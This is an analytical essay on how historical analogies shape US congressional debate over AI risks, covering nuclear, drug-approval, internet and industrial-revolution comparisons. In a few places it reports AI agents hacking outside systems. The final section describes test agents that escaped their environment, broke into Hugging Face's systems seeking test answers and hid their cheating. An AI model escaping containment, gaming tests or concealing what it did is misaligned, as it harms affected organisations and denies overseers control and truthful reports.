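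Fear of an AI catastrophe does not by itself determine which department legislators would give authority to. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, proposed a bill in July 2026 to prevent "catastrophic harm" from AI. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies.

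Expertise and convenience are enough to explain why Hawley and Blumenthal chose the department, and there is no direct evidence that the nuclear analogy influenced them. Its influence is hard to rule out, however, because the department gained its expertise in secret and dangerous technology largely by building bombs. Early drafts of the bill, or interviews with the staff who wrote it, might show whether anyone had nuclear history in mind. Despite the choice of department, the Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee, which handles most technology bills, rather than to a committee that deals with energy or weapons.

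The bill's list of "adverse AI incidents" includes loss of control, deception of a system's operators, weaponization by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". The inclusion of labor doesn't follow from the comparison with the bomb, but Blumenthal had called job loss his biggest nightmare in 2023. The list omits misinformation and addictive chatbots, though the senators had not neglected these risks. Both had taken part in hearings on them, and in October 2025 they introduced a separate bill to keep AI companions away from minors.

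*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that by September 2026, AI agents had hacked outside systems and the two senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill. At a hearing on such agents that month, Blumenthal urged support for the Energy Department program, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

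### What scholars do with the comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, by Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University, reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language texts that combined "artificial intelligence" with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", and found more in their reference lists. She kept works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. People who think nuclear history has nothing to teach about AI are unlikely to write such works, so the review cannot show how many experts reject the comparison.

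Hatz sorts the works by the problem they address:

- **The early years of a new technology.** Some works study the 1940s, when governments seriously discussed giving an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the American version, the Baruch Plan. One author concludes that rivals will see a plan as unfair if it locks in one country's lead.
- **Security and strategy.** Others adapt the theory of deterrence. One proposal is that the threat of sabotage could discourage any country from trying to dominate through superintelligence, much as the threat of retaliation discourages nuclear attack.
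- **International institutions.** Many works consider an IAEA for AI, and most of them stress its limits. Several prefer to monitor chips, which are easier to find than software.
- **Safety rules within a country.** The newest group looks at how governments regulate nuclear power. One recommendation is that AI developers should have to demonstrate that certain risks stay below a limit fixed in advance.

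Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Governments controlled nuclear research from early on, but private companies lead in AI. Inspectors can detect radioactive material far more easily than software. Experts also disagree about how dangerous AI is, and AI changes faster than treaties do.

Hatz accepts these differences but replies that the comparison can be useful without close similarity. It provides a precise vocabulary for strategic problems and examples of failed policies to avoid, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Even the differences can help, because it is useful to learn that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

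### Testing Hatz's reply on legislators

The use of "proliferation" by Clark, a witness at the June 2025 hearing, supports Hatz's point about vocabulary. The word let him treat misuse and loss of control as problems that spread with the technology, whichever country is ahead. The members who spoke of an arms race were less precise. Hatz found that scholars tend to agree that competition in AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon. Moulton used the term when talking about warfare, but Torres applied it to the whole contest over superintelligence, and Hinson to the subject of the hearing.

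Moolenaar came close to using nuclear history as a source of warnings when he asked Mahnken what to learn from early controls on nuclear technology. Mahnken said the controls had slowed the spread of weapons because they covered a well-defined set of materials and know-how that few people had. AI fits that description badly, since researchers publish many of their methods and anyone can download some powerful models. Moolenaar could have followed up by asking which parts of AI a government could still control, but his next question was about immigration.

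Torres did better when, after calling for AI dominance "with the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", he asked Clark whether that was the right way to think about the competition or a false analogy. Clark replied that the starting point was different because private companies had built frontier AI, but that the United States should still keep the energy and computing power for it at home. Torres followed up on energy. He said China had added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States just over 50, and he criticized a bill that would cut tax credits for clean energy. In his five minutes, the comparison with the Manhattan Project led mainly to a discussion of solar power.

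He also described the wartime project as a race between the United States and Nazi Germany. The German effort had stalled by 1942, and by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the United States carried on. This history is a reason to find out how far along a rival is before giving up caution for speed. Clark later recommended that American intelligence agencies assess China's progress in AI, though he did not mention Germany.

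It is harder to judge whether nuclear history makes legislators more willing to consider bold proposals. Hawley and Blumenthal put nationalization in their bill, and Moulton wanted an international agreement but cited the Geneva Conventions, not a nuclear treaty, as the model. Hatz's reply works better for scholars than for legislators, because a scholar can spend pages on the differences between AI and the bomb, while a member with five minutes depends on a witness to point them out and may then move on.

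### Jobs and everyday harms

In the race version of the comparison, a risk can stay on the agenda if someone attributes it to China. At the June 2025 hearing, Krishnamoorthi showed that Claude refused to write a blog post promoting eating disorders, while the Chinese model DeepSeek agreed to. Dunn's question about hidden behavior was about Chinese AI. Clark said of AI systems that act against their creators' wishes, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China." In September, Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked how to stop Chinese and Russian bots from spreading misinformation, and Hammond answered that America should stop selling those countries the technology that runs the bots.

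Job loss is harder to blame on a rival, because American companies are the ones replacing American workers. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, said in September that recent AI hearings had paid less attention to job loss. Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, raised labor at the June hearing by calling the workforce the country's "greatest competitive advantage", and compared AI with the automation and offshoring that had hurt her district. The competitiveness argument supports training programs, but it is less help to workers whose replacement would make the country more competitive. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, raised jobs without mentioning the race. Clark told him to start by collecting data, while Beall warned that people might become "unemployable".

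When legislators treat AI as a race, everyday harms such as scams and biased hiring tools also get less attention, because the laws against them can look like obstacles. Fabrizio's proposed pause would have stopped states from enforcing many such laws before Congress had passed anything to replace them.

The containment version leaves more room for these concerns, and British members raised them alongside extinction. But licensing and inspection are designed for a small number of very powerful systems. Someone can clone a grandchild's voice to ask for money using a model far too small to reach the threshold in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill.

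## Hearings that compare AI with biotechnology and medicines

Legislators bring biology into discussions of AI in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some present biotechnology as a field whose scientists restrained themselves, usually citing the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Some want an agency to approve AI models before release, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. Others warn that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. That warning is a claim about what AI can do, not an analogy. Evidence about AI can support or refute it directly, so it does not belong in a count of comparisons.

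### Biological weapons at the July 2023 hearing

The Judiciary subcommittee held its second AI hearing on 25 July 2023. The witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) sorted AI's risks by how soon they might arise. Bias and misinformation were already present. Within two or three years, AI might be good enough at science for people to misuse it on a large scale, especially in biology. Later, people might struggle to control autonomous systems. He wanted the senators to concentrate on misuse. He thought the problem of control was too abstract and distant for policymakers to address directly, and that dealing with nearer risks would be good practice for it.

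Amodei's evidence was a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that is not in textbooks or on Google. The models of 2023 could supply part of it, though unreliably, and Amodei expected a substantial risk that later models would supply the rest. He gave few details in public and offered private briefings, so nobody could check the study from the hearing record. Anthropic acted on the forecast in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards as a precaution, because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make such weapons.

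Amodei's written testimony also asked for safety tests at regular checkpoints during training, and for tests of whether a system could escape control. His spoken opening left out both and asked for tests before models "can be released to the public at all", though he mentioned autonomous replication later in the hearing. His short speaking slot is enough to explain the omission, and he compared testing AI to testing cars and airplanes, not medicines.

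Blumenthal was the only senator who took up biological weapons, and his first question was about elections, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record. Hawley asked about Google's stake in Anthropic, chip factories in Taiwan and badly paid workers in Kenya. Klobuchar asked about election fakes and phone scams, and Blackburn about privacy and musicians' incomes. When Blumenthal returned to biology in the second round, he imagined a superhuman AI that could "on its own, develop a pandemic virus". Amodei had described people misusing AI, but Blumenthal described a loss of control, so even a discussion of biological weapons can shift away from misuse.

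### Ethics boards and incident reports

Some speakers at the July hearing wanted to borrow rules from biology and medicine, though no speaker mentioned Asilomar or the FDA. Bengio proposed that universities set up ethics review boards for AI, "just like we have for biology and medicine". He worried that a rich bad actor could use a university's published code to build something dangerous. Like the federal guidelines on recombinant DNA, his boards would have had no power over companies, which train the strongest models.

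Blumenthal pointed out that makers of medicines and aircraft have to report failures. He said an AI company could have an "Oh, my God, how did that happen?" incident and never disclose it. All three witnesses supported a duty to report. Such a duty could cover an accident inside a company before any customer had used the model, so comparing AI with medicines does not have to limit legislators' attention to the moment of release.

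A few minutes earlier, Blumenthal had asked about "safety brakes" for an AI model "spreading like a virus". He may have meant a computer virus or a biological one, but either way he was using the comparison to describe a system that copies itself, which is a loss-of-control risk.

### "Less focus" on catastrophe

Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 19 September 2023. She said Congress had paid considerable attention to many of AI's dangers to public safety, but that there had been "less focus on so-called catastrophic risks", such as AI that helps terrorists obtain unconventional weapons (Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Advanced Technology* (2023)). She gave no figures, but the questions at the July hearing fit her impression.

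The witnesses treated biology as a field where people might misuse AI, but they disagreed about how much AI would add to the danger. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said biological weapons had become much easier to develop. The American program in the Second World War employed about 4,000 people, more than 500 of them highly trained scientists. In the 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo completed many of the steps with a handful of trained staff, although its attacks with biological weapons failed. Allen added that existing controls rely on lists of known pathogens, and AI might help someone design an unlisted one.

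Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a research organization, argued that technical knowledge was the last barrier to causing a pandemic. Someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb still has to obtain the fissile material, but human cells are "the factories for a pandemic". Dewey Murdick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology replied that the information barrier was already extremely low, so chatbots might not change much. He thought screening orders for synthetic DNA probably deserved higher priority.

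This dispute can be tested by experiment, unlike one over whether AI resembles a medicine. RAND was already comparing teams that planned a biological attack with and without AI. In January 2024 it reported no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. The result supported Murdick's view of the models available in 2023, but it is weak evidence about the much more capable models that followed.

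Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, said he was "more terrified" of AI than hopeful about it. He described a proposal resembling a drug trial, in which experts would look for ways to abuse each new generation of AI during a trial period before it reached the public.

Alstott compared his proposal with the Federal Aviation Administration's review of rocket launches. That comparison also suggests a single decision just before launch, but he asked for risk assessments before training, at intervals during it and before release. His technical knowledge seems to have shaped his proposal more than the comparison did. Two of his six recommendations concerned the companies that make synthetic genes, which suggests that the best defense against AI-assisted biological attacks may not involve regulating AI.

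### How drug approval works

At the May 2023 hearing, Marcus asked for a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy AI widely. Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, explained the principle behind such reviews. He listed nuclear power, aviation, pharmaceuticals and sandwiches as risky things that governments have regulated reasonably well. In each case, the provider has to show that the product meets safety criteria before selling it, and "if that's not possible, so be it," he wrote.

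A company with a new drug usually begins with laboratory and animal tests. Before giving the drug to people, it must submit its plans to the FDA, which can block them. Human trials normally have three phases. In the first, researchers give the drug to a few dozen volunteers, often healthy, to study its safety and find a suitable dose. In the second, they give it to up to several hundred patients to see whether it appears to work. In the third, they test it in hundreds or thousands of patients, typically comparing it with a placebo or an existing treatment.

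The company has to prove that the drug is safe and effective for a stated use, rather than the FDA having to prove that it is dangerous. After approval, the company must keep reporting serious side effects. Congress built this system largely in response to disasters. Lawmakers required proof of safety in 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and proof of effectiveness in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly in other countries.

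### Where a general-purpose model differs from a drug

A blood pressure drug has a stated use, so a trial can measure its effect on blood pressure. A general-purpose AI model has no comparable stated use, because the same model writes software, answers medical questions and drafts letters. Regulators cannot weigh its benefits against its risks for uses nobody has thought of yet. Doctors may also prescribe an approved drug for a new purpose, but the drug stays the same chemical, whereas people can retrain an AI model or connect it to new tools after its approval.

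Drug trials also depend on the participants resembling future patients. The most important user for biological misuse may be one person in many millions who is trying to defeat the model's safeguards, and an ordinary sample of users would probably not include such a person. Testers therefore have to act as attackers, and their results depend on their skill. Blumenthal noted in July 2023 that Anthropic had used leading biosecurity experts for this work, while another company had apparently used graduate students.

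Deciding what standard a model must meet is harder. Russell acknowledged that nobody could yet write a useful safety criterion that would prohibit only the systems that threaten human existence. An agency could still refuse models that fail narrower tests, such as not helping to make weapons. Russell's own minimum rules prohibited systems from copying themselves or breaking into other computers. He also said that passing such tests would not prove a model safe.

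The drug comparison is most misleading about when harm can begin. An AI model can do damage while its developer is training it, testing it or using it internally, whereas a drug in storage harms nobody. If legislators remember drug approval only as permission to sell, they will look for danger at release and may miss earlier problems.

Drug regulation actually starts much earlier than that. The FDA reviews a company's plans before the first person takes a dose, and it inspects factories. Part of the problem is that politicians borrow only the best-known step, whereas a faithful copy for AI would include reviews before training or internal use, much as Alstott recommended.

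AI can be difficult to regulate even when it has a defined use. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for public comments on how to regulate medical devices that contain generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

### Laboratory accidents

Biotechnology's laboratory accidents are a much better precedent for loss of control than drug approval is. In 1978, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England, died of smallpox after catching the virus in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. Experts still disagree about how it reached her. The next year, anthrax leaked from a military facility in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

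Neither case involved a product on sale or a deliberate attack. A legislator who compared AI companies with these laboratories would have reason to ask how the companies contain dangerous models, who inspects the companies and whether they have to report a model's escape. Some developers already use the comparison. On the day of Hassan's hearing, Anthropic published a safety policy with levels of precaution loosely modeled on laboratory biosafety levels.

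Whether a comparison with biotechnology turns legislators' attention toward terrorists depends on which part of biotechnology's history they draw on. Nobody at the July 2023 hearing mentioned a laboratory accident, although Blumenthal referred to diseases that might result from "mistakes, not malign intention".

The precedent could also make AI look easier to contain than it is. A virus can mutate, but it can't search for weaknesses in the laboratory that holds it, whereas an AI model that is good at hacking may find flaws in its containment that its developers overlooked.

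### "Just like an FDA drug"

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company restricted access to it. On 6 May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said the administration might create a process to ensure such models were released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) links the plan to cyber risks to businesses and government networks, so the comparison with medicines had little to do with biology.

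It alarmed the industry. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, offered reassurance on social media, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess*. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied against the planned order. President Trump called off the signing on 21 May. Yet the order had disclaimed any mandatory authority (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), so it was much weaker than drug approval.

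The version Trump signed on 2 June lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if their developers volunteer (Fortune (2026)). Sacks responded to fears that it could become an "FDA for AI" by stressing that it forbids new licensing, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). By then the comparison was more useful to opponents of regulation, who used it to mean delay, than to supporters. Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency three years earlier, urged lawmakers that week to reject mandatory approval before release and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*).

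### The letter of 13 May 2026

A week after Hassett's remark, 35 members of the House, 19 Republicans and 16 Democrats, wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Their letter, published by Representative Latta's office (2026), is mostly about hacking. Anthropic had reported that Mythos found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software and that more than 99 percent of them had not been patched. The members asked for a plan to handle the large number of discoveries and to give trusted defenders access to such models.

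In their letter, the members did not compare AI with medicines or mention Asilomar. They named biology, along with chemistry and nuclear technology, among the fields in which AI might soon acquire dangerous abilities. They also asked the government to watch for sudden jumps in AI's ability to do AI research, including the development of successor models. That request could draw attention to what happens inside companies before they release a model.

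The emergencies they listed, however, were theft of a model, unauthorized access to one, copying by rivals, powerful foreign or freely downloadable models, and the release of an American model with weak safeguards. None involved a model acting against its own developer. The members focused on outsiders and release without using the drug comparison, which weakens the case that the comparison leads other legislators to focus on the same risks. The members had more immediate reasons, since unauthorized users had reportedly gained access to Mythos through an outside vendor.

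A House Homeland Security subcommittee hearing on 4 June also treated frontier models mainly as a cybersecurity problem, according to a summary by Legis1. Later that month, a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) raised reports that the government had told its own AI testing center to stop publishing its findings. By contrast, the FDA publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. In August, senators told the administration that evaluating frontier models ultimately required a statutory framework (Senator Schiff's office, 2026).

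In a letter of 10 August published by Representative Casar's office (2026), House members asked the Speaker to schedule hearings because test models from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organizations. A rule that applied only at public release would have come too late to prevent this, but rules that followed drug regulation more closely might have applied in time. A company running a drug trial must report serious and unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, long before the drug could go on sale.

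## Hearings that compare AI with the early internet and the industrial revolution

Opponents of an "FDA for AI" often cite the internet of the 1990s. They argue that Congress mostly left it alone and that the United States came to lead the world in it. Comparisons with the industrial revolution are similarly reassuring about work, since the machines that destroyed old trades eventually made most people richer. Both comparisons usually present AI as a source of growth, so they matter most in debates about labor risk and whether to regulate AI at all.

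### The case for a light touch

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued from the example of the early internet when he chaired a hearing on 8 May 2025. According to the official record, *Winning the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2025), he said that Congress had deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and in 1998 had stopped states from holding back online commerce with taxes. By 2000, he said, the country had seen five straight years of record gains in productivity and investment growth. Europe had regulated heavily instead. Cruz said that the two economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50 percent larger.

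Ted Cruz concluded that Congress should regulate AI lightly and keep states from overregulating it. Afterwards he called American leadership of the internet the "direct result" of decisions made in the 1990s, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. In September he released a framework and a draft bill for a regulatory "sandbox", which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules (Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025)).

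Sam Altman, who had asked the Senate for a licensing agency two years earlier, now said that a European system of advance approval would be "disastrous". He also offered some direct evidence about AI, saying that OpenAI's staff joke that each new product is "not available in the EU" because European rules require a long process before release. Such delays harm European users, but they do not show that light rules made the United States the leader.

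### Did light regulation produce American leadership?

The dates fit Cruz's claim poorly. American companies dominated computing before 1996. Amazon was founded in 1994, Google in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, while most of the European laws that critics complain about came later. The law professor Anu Bradford argues in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) that such laws do not explain Europe's weakness in technology. The main ones Bradford lists are a privacy regulation from 2016 and two laws on online platforms from 2022.

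In 2000, the European Union gave platforms liability protection similar to Section 230, according to CEPA's *Europe Didn't Always Preach Regulation*, which dates Europe's turn to regulation to around 2010. Nicklas Lundblad, who wrote the piece, used to work on public policy for Google DeepMind and wants Europe to be more enthusiastic about technology.

Europe had a privacy directive from 1995, and some scholars think its early rules mattered. Anupam Chander, whose work Bradford discusses, argues that strict privacy law held back European start-ups while American companies benefited from weak privacy rules and limited liability. His argument is most plausible for companies that depend on personal data or on what their users post, and explains less about computer chips or online shopping.

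CSIS's *Who's Leaving Whom in the Dust?* goes further and blames regulation in the 1990s for years of lost European growth. It cites growth of 19 percent in the American economy between 2008 and 2018, compared with a little over 11 percent in Europe's. But that period includes the euro debt crisis, which had nothing to do with internet law. Cruz's figures have a similar problem, because he attributed the American lead to both technology and shale oil and gas, and shale production did not depend on light regulation of websites. The American population has also grown by nearly a third since 1993, compared with less than a tenth in the EU, and the present gap between the economies is much smaller after adjusting for prices.

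Bradford attributes the remaining gap in technology to other differences. European companies have to sell across many languages and legal systems, whereas Amazon could start with a huge national market for books in English. European companies also find it harder to raise money for expansion, face harsher bankruptcy laws and less flexible labor markets, and attract fewer skilled immigrants. These explanations are hard to separate, but they make it unlikely that light regulation was the main cause.

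Bradford's evidence does support a different part of Cruz's argument. If Europe suffers from having many sets of rules, Congress has a reason to prefer one national AI law to fifty state laws. ITIF's *Europe's Innovation Lethargy* (2025) includes the same criticism of the EU's 27 national systems. But a single national law can be strict, and Cruz combined the case for one law with the case for light regulation. At the end of the hearing, he asked the witnesses whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" on comprehensive state AI laws or some other way for federal law to override them. Altman said he was not sure what a learning period meant, but that one light federal approach "sounds great".

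The tax law of 1998 is a weak precedent for such a pause. Congress passed it for three years and extended it later, though Cruz called it a ten-year moratorium. It covered taxes on internet access and taxes that singled out online commerce, and states could still enforce their fraud and consumer protection laws. Thirteen days after Cruz's hearing, a House subcommittee discussed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. The U.S. Congress (2025) listed Bradford's article among the documents for that session. The Senate rejected a ban of this kind in July.

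### Other lessons from the same history

Several senators at the May hearing gave a different account of the early internet. Tammy Duckworth, an Illinois Democrat, said it began as publicly funded research and asked whether anyone believed that Elon Musk's cost-cutting office would have spared the project. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, said that shared technical standards had let the internet grow faster. Cruz replied that "standards" was often a code word for regulation.

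Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, used privacy law to warn that a country that does nothing cannot influence what others do. The United States never passed a national privacy law and Europe passed two, so most American companies of any size now follow European rules at home. Smith still praised Cruz's lightweight approach, but as a model to build and promote abroad rather than a reason to have no rules.

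Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, raised the objection closest to the social media comparison. He asked Altman whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children, and Altman answered, "I would say not particularly." Moreno did not want to overregulate AI, but he asked OpenAI to help write a framework for children early on. The internet's history can therefore support either Cruz's confidence or Moreno's worry, depending on whether a senator judges it by investment or by its effects on children.

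Altman was also selective, welcoming a comparison that suggested fewer rules for his company and resisting one that suggested more. He wanted the country to repeat what had happened with the internet, but when Senator Eric Schmitt asked about censorship, Altman warned that it was "easy to make too many analogies" with social media.

### Which risks a light touch leaves out

In the internet argument, the danger is regulation itself rather than any particular AI risk, which raises the standard that other risks must meet before Congress acts. In his opening remarks, Cruz named only one harm from AI that he wanted Congress to prevent, which was defeat by China. When he mentioned testing for discrimination, he mocked it.

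Cruz's position still allowed some regulation. He and Amy Klobuchar had sponsored the Take It Down Act, which was then on its way to the president and requires platforms to act after someone has posted an image. He opposed audits, licenses and safety tests, which are meant to prevent harm before it happens, so his argument applies most strongly against efforts to address misuse and loss of control.

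The questions that day fit this pattern. Senators asked about children, deepfakes, bias, privacy, the environment, electricity and exports. Biological weapons came up in one of Smith's answers about selling chips abroad. Loss of control came up only in a joke about *Terminator* and in a question from John Fetterman, a Pennsylvania Democrat, about the "singularity", the idea that AI might improve itself beyond human understanding. Altman recommended "humility and some caution". John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about independent testing but not about which dangers the testers should look for. Altman had predicted in his written statement that artificial general intelligence would arrive during President Trump's term, but nobody asked him how anyone would control it.

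The comparison does not fully explain this. The Senate Commerce Committee had already announced, in *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), that the hearing would be about how removing regulatory barriers could speed up innovation, and all four witnesses ran technology companies.

Even if light rules did help the internet, the case for repeating them with AI depends on how easily Congress could correct a mistake. Congress had time to replace a bad rule for message boards, but a new rule could not take back a dangerous AI model that someone had already released for anyone to download.

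### Two versions of the industrial revolution

Cruz also called AI "a new global industrial revolution" that could create jobs. In May 2023, Richard Blumenthal had used almost the same words to describe his "biggest nightmare", the displacement of millions of workers. Each man could find support in a different period of British history.

Industrialization eventually made British workers far better off, and new occupations replaced the old ones, but the early decades were much harder. The economic historian Robert Allen estimates that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Historians dispute the exact figures, but few think that wages kept up with output. Handloom weavers, who made cloth at home, saw their earnings fall by more than half between about 1805 and 1820, and many kept working at the trade for decades as power looms took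 it over. When textile workers smashed machines, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812. Wages grew roughly in line with output only after the middle of the nineteenth century, too late to help many workers who had lost their trades.

Representative Eric Burlison's comparison of AI with the tractor comes from American farming, where the change was gentler. Farming employed about 41 percent of American workers in 1900 and about 2 percent in 2000. Because the decline took a century, much of it could happen as farmers' children chose other work. If AI caused a similar decline in office work in ten years, workers would have to change occupations mid-career.

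Altman treated speed as the main difference between AI and earlier technologies when Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, questioned him in May 2025. Peters recalled Altman saying in a private meeting that AI could eliminate 70 percent of jobs or more. Altman told the committee that societies can absorb enormous change given enough time, but that this change "could be pretty fast". He proposed giving people AI tools early so that they could adapt.

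Peters then made the reassuring historical comparison himself, remarking that people a hundred years ago could not have imagined today's jobs. Altman agreed and said that programmers were now far more productive and companies still hired them. Peters next asked about open standards for computer hardware, though neither man had said what would happen to workers during a fast transition. Peters had only a few minutes, but the comparison also made it easier for him to leave the subject.

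Smith used the industrial revolution to argue for moving quickly. His written statement described three industrial revolutions, driven by ironworking, by electricity and machine tools, and by computer chips and software. He argued that the countries that gained most were those that adopted the new technology widely and trained people to use it. On this account, the danger is a shortage of skilled workers, and Smith estimated that the United States would need half a million new electricians over the next decade. He may be right about electricians, but that demand would do little to help accountants whose employers no longer need them.

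### The workforce forum and the roadmap

Labor risk has also reached the Senate's agenda without a historical comparison to prompt it. In the fall of 2023, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, held nine private forums with more than 150 experts. One forum covered the workforce, and others covered elections, national security and protection against AI risks. The senators had set aside time for each subject before anyone at the forums could compare AI with an earlier technology.

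In the policy roadmap that followed in May 2024, the senators reported wide agreement that workers at every level, from manual jobs to top executives, were worried. They encouraged companies to consult workers and unions, and encouraged committees to write bills on retraining. They also wanted Congress to explore what to do if general-purpose AI displaced workers in the long term. They supported spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defense, but gave no spending figure in the section on workers.

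Retraining fits the belief that new jobs will replace old ones, but it is also what Congress usually offers people who lose their jobs. The senators made no historical comparison in their section on the workforce, so there is little reason to think one led to their recommendations.

They also welcomed a bill to have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how automation affects employment, but it never became law. In November 2025, Josh Hawley and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, were still seeking basic figures with a bill that would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI. Without such data, legislators have to rely more on history and executives' predictions.

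### Why parties said so little about jobs

Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* that AI and automation received little attention in party platforms or parties' social media posts in Europe and the United States. Voters were more interested. In the researchers' survey of 11,418 people in Germany, Italy and the United States in October and early November 2024, 66 percent of those who had not read any political message expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 64 percent of that group wanted politicians to intervene.

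The other respondents read a statement by an invented politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity and new jobs, much as in the reassuring account of the industrial revolution. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of fewer jobs and worse conditions, and a balanced version combined the two. The researchers tested the conclusions that politicians draw from comparisons with earlier technologies, but not the comparisons themselves.

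| Change compared with people who read no statement | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want politicians to intervene | −2.6 points | +4.0 points | +6.7 points |
| Mention job losses as a reason | −2.9 points | +5.5 points | +12.1 points |
| Willing to sign a petition on AI | −3.0 points | −3.5 points | No significant change |

The warning changed people's answers more than the reassurance did, but about two months later Battiston and colleagues found no remaining effect on policy preferences among the 2,991 people they surveyed again.

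They conclude that making AI a political issue discourages people from acting, which gives parties a reason to keep quiet. The petition results only partly support this. Willingness to sign fell after the optimistic and balanced statements but not significantly after the pessimistic one, so a party that wanted to campaign against job losses had little reason to worry about discouraging people. Their other explanations are more convincing. Nobody knew who would gain or lose from AI, so parties could not tell which voters to court. The pessimistic statement also raised support for redistribution no more than the optimistic one did, so left-wing parties had no obvious advantage.

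Reassuring comparisons are a weaker explanation. Two-thirds of people expected AI to destroy jobs, so comparisons with the industrial revolution had not reassured most of them. The comparisons might have reassured politicians more than voters, but Blumenthal and others had been raising job loss in hearings since 2023.

The lack of visible job losses probably mattered more. American unemployment was about 4 percent at the time of the survey. Evidence from the following year was mixed. In August 2025, Stanford economists reported that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed work. In October, the Budget Lab at Yale found no clear disruption in the labor market as a whole. A party could reasonably have waited for better evidence, although waiting also let it avoid an argument with employers.

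In the United States, the silence on job losses ended with the 2026 campaign, when candidates of both parties ran on the issue. Voters had already been worried in 2024, and the history of the industrial revolution had not changed since then, so the shift is easier to explain if candidates had seen more evidence of lost jobs or had come to think that the issue would win votes. Utility bills were also an issue in that campaign. At the May 2025 hearing, Fetterman had cited a newspaper report that data centers could raise household bills by as much as 20 percent. Neither the early internet nor the industrial revolution offers an obvious precedent for that complaint.

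## Rival explanations: incidents, parties, committees and witnesses

A comparison was seldom the only thing that could have drawn legislators' attention to a particular AI risk. It may only have accompanied attention that had another cause. We would expect to see different evidence for each possible cause.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Comparisons | Members raise different risks when the comparison changes, even if little else does |
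| Party and ideology | Members of a party stress the same risks whichever comparison they use |
| Committee jurisdiction | Members raise the risks that belong to the committee they are sitting on |
| Witnesses and industry | Members raise the risks their witnesses know about, or the ones companies want to discuss |
| Constituents | Members raise the risks that worry voters most, especially job loss |
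| Events | Attention jumps soon after a real case, across parties and committees, while the comparisons stay much the same |

These explanations overlap, since an event can lead a committee to invite different witnesses. The best chance to tell them apart came in 2026, because a serious case of AI agents acting against their developer's wishes became public partway through the year.

### Before and after the Hugging Face incident

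In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*, the agents were looking for answers to the test they were taking and tried to hide their cheating. Nobody had asked them to attack anyone, so the incident was a real example of loss-of-control risk.

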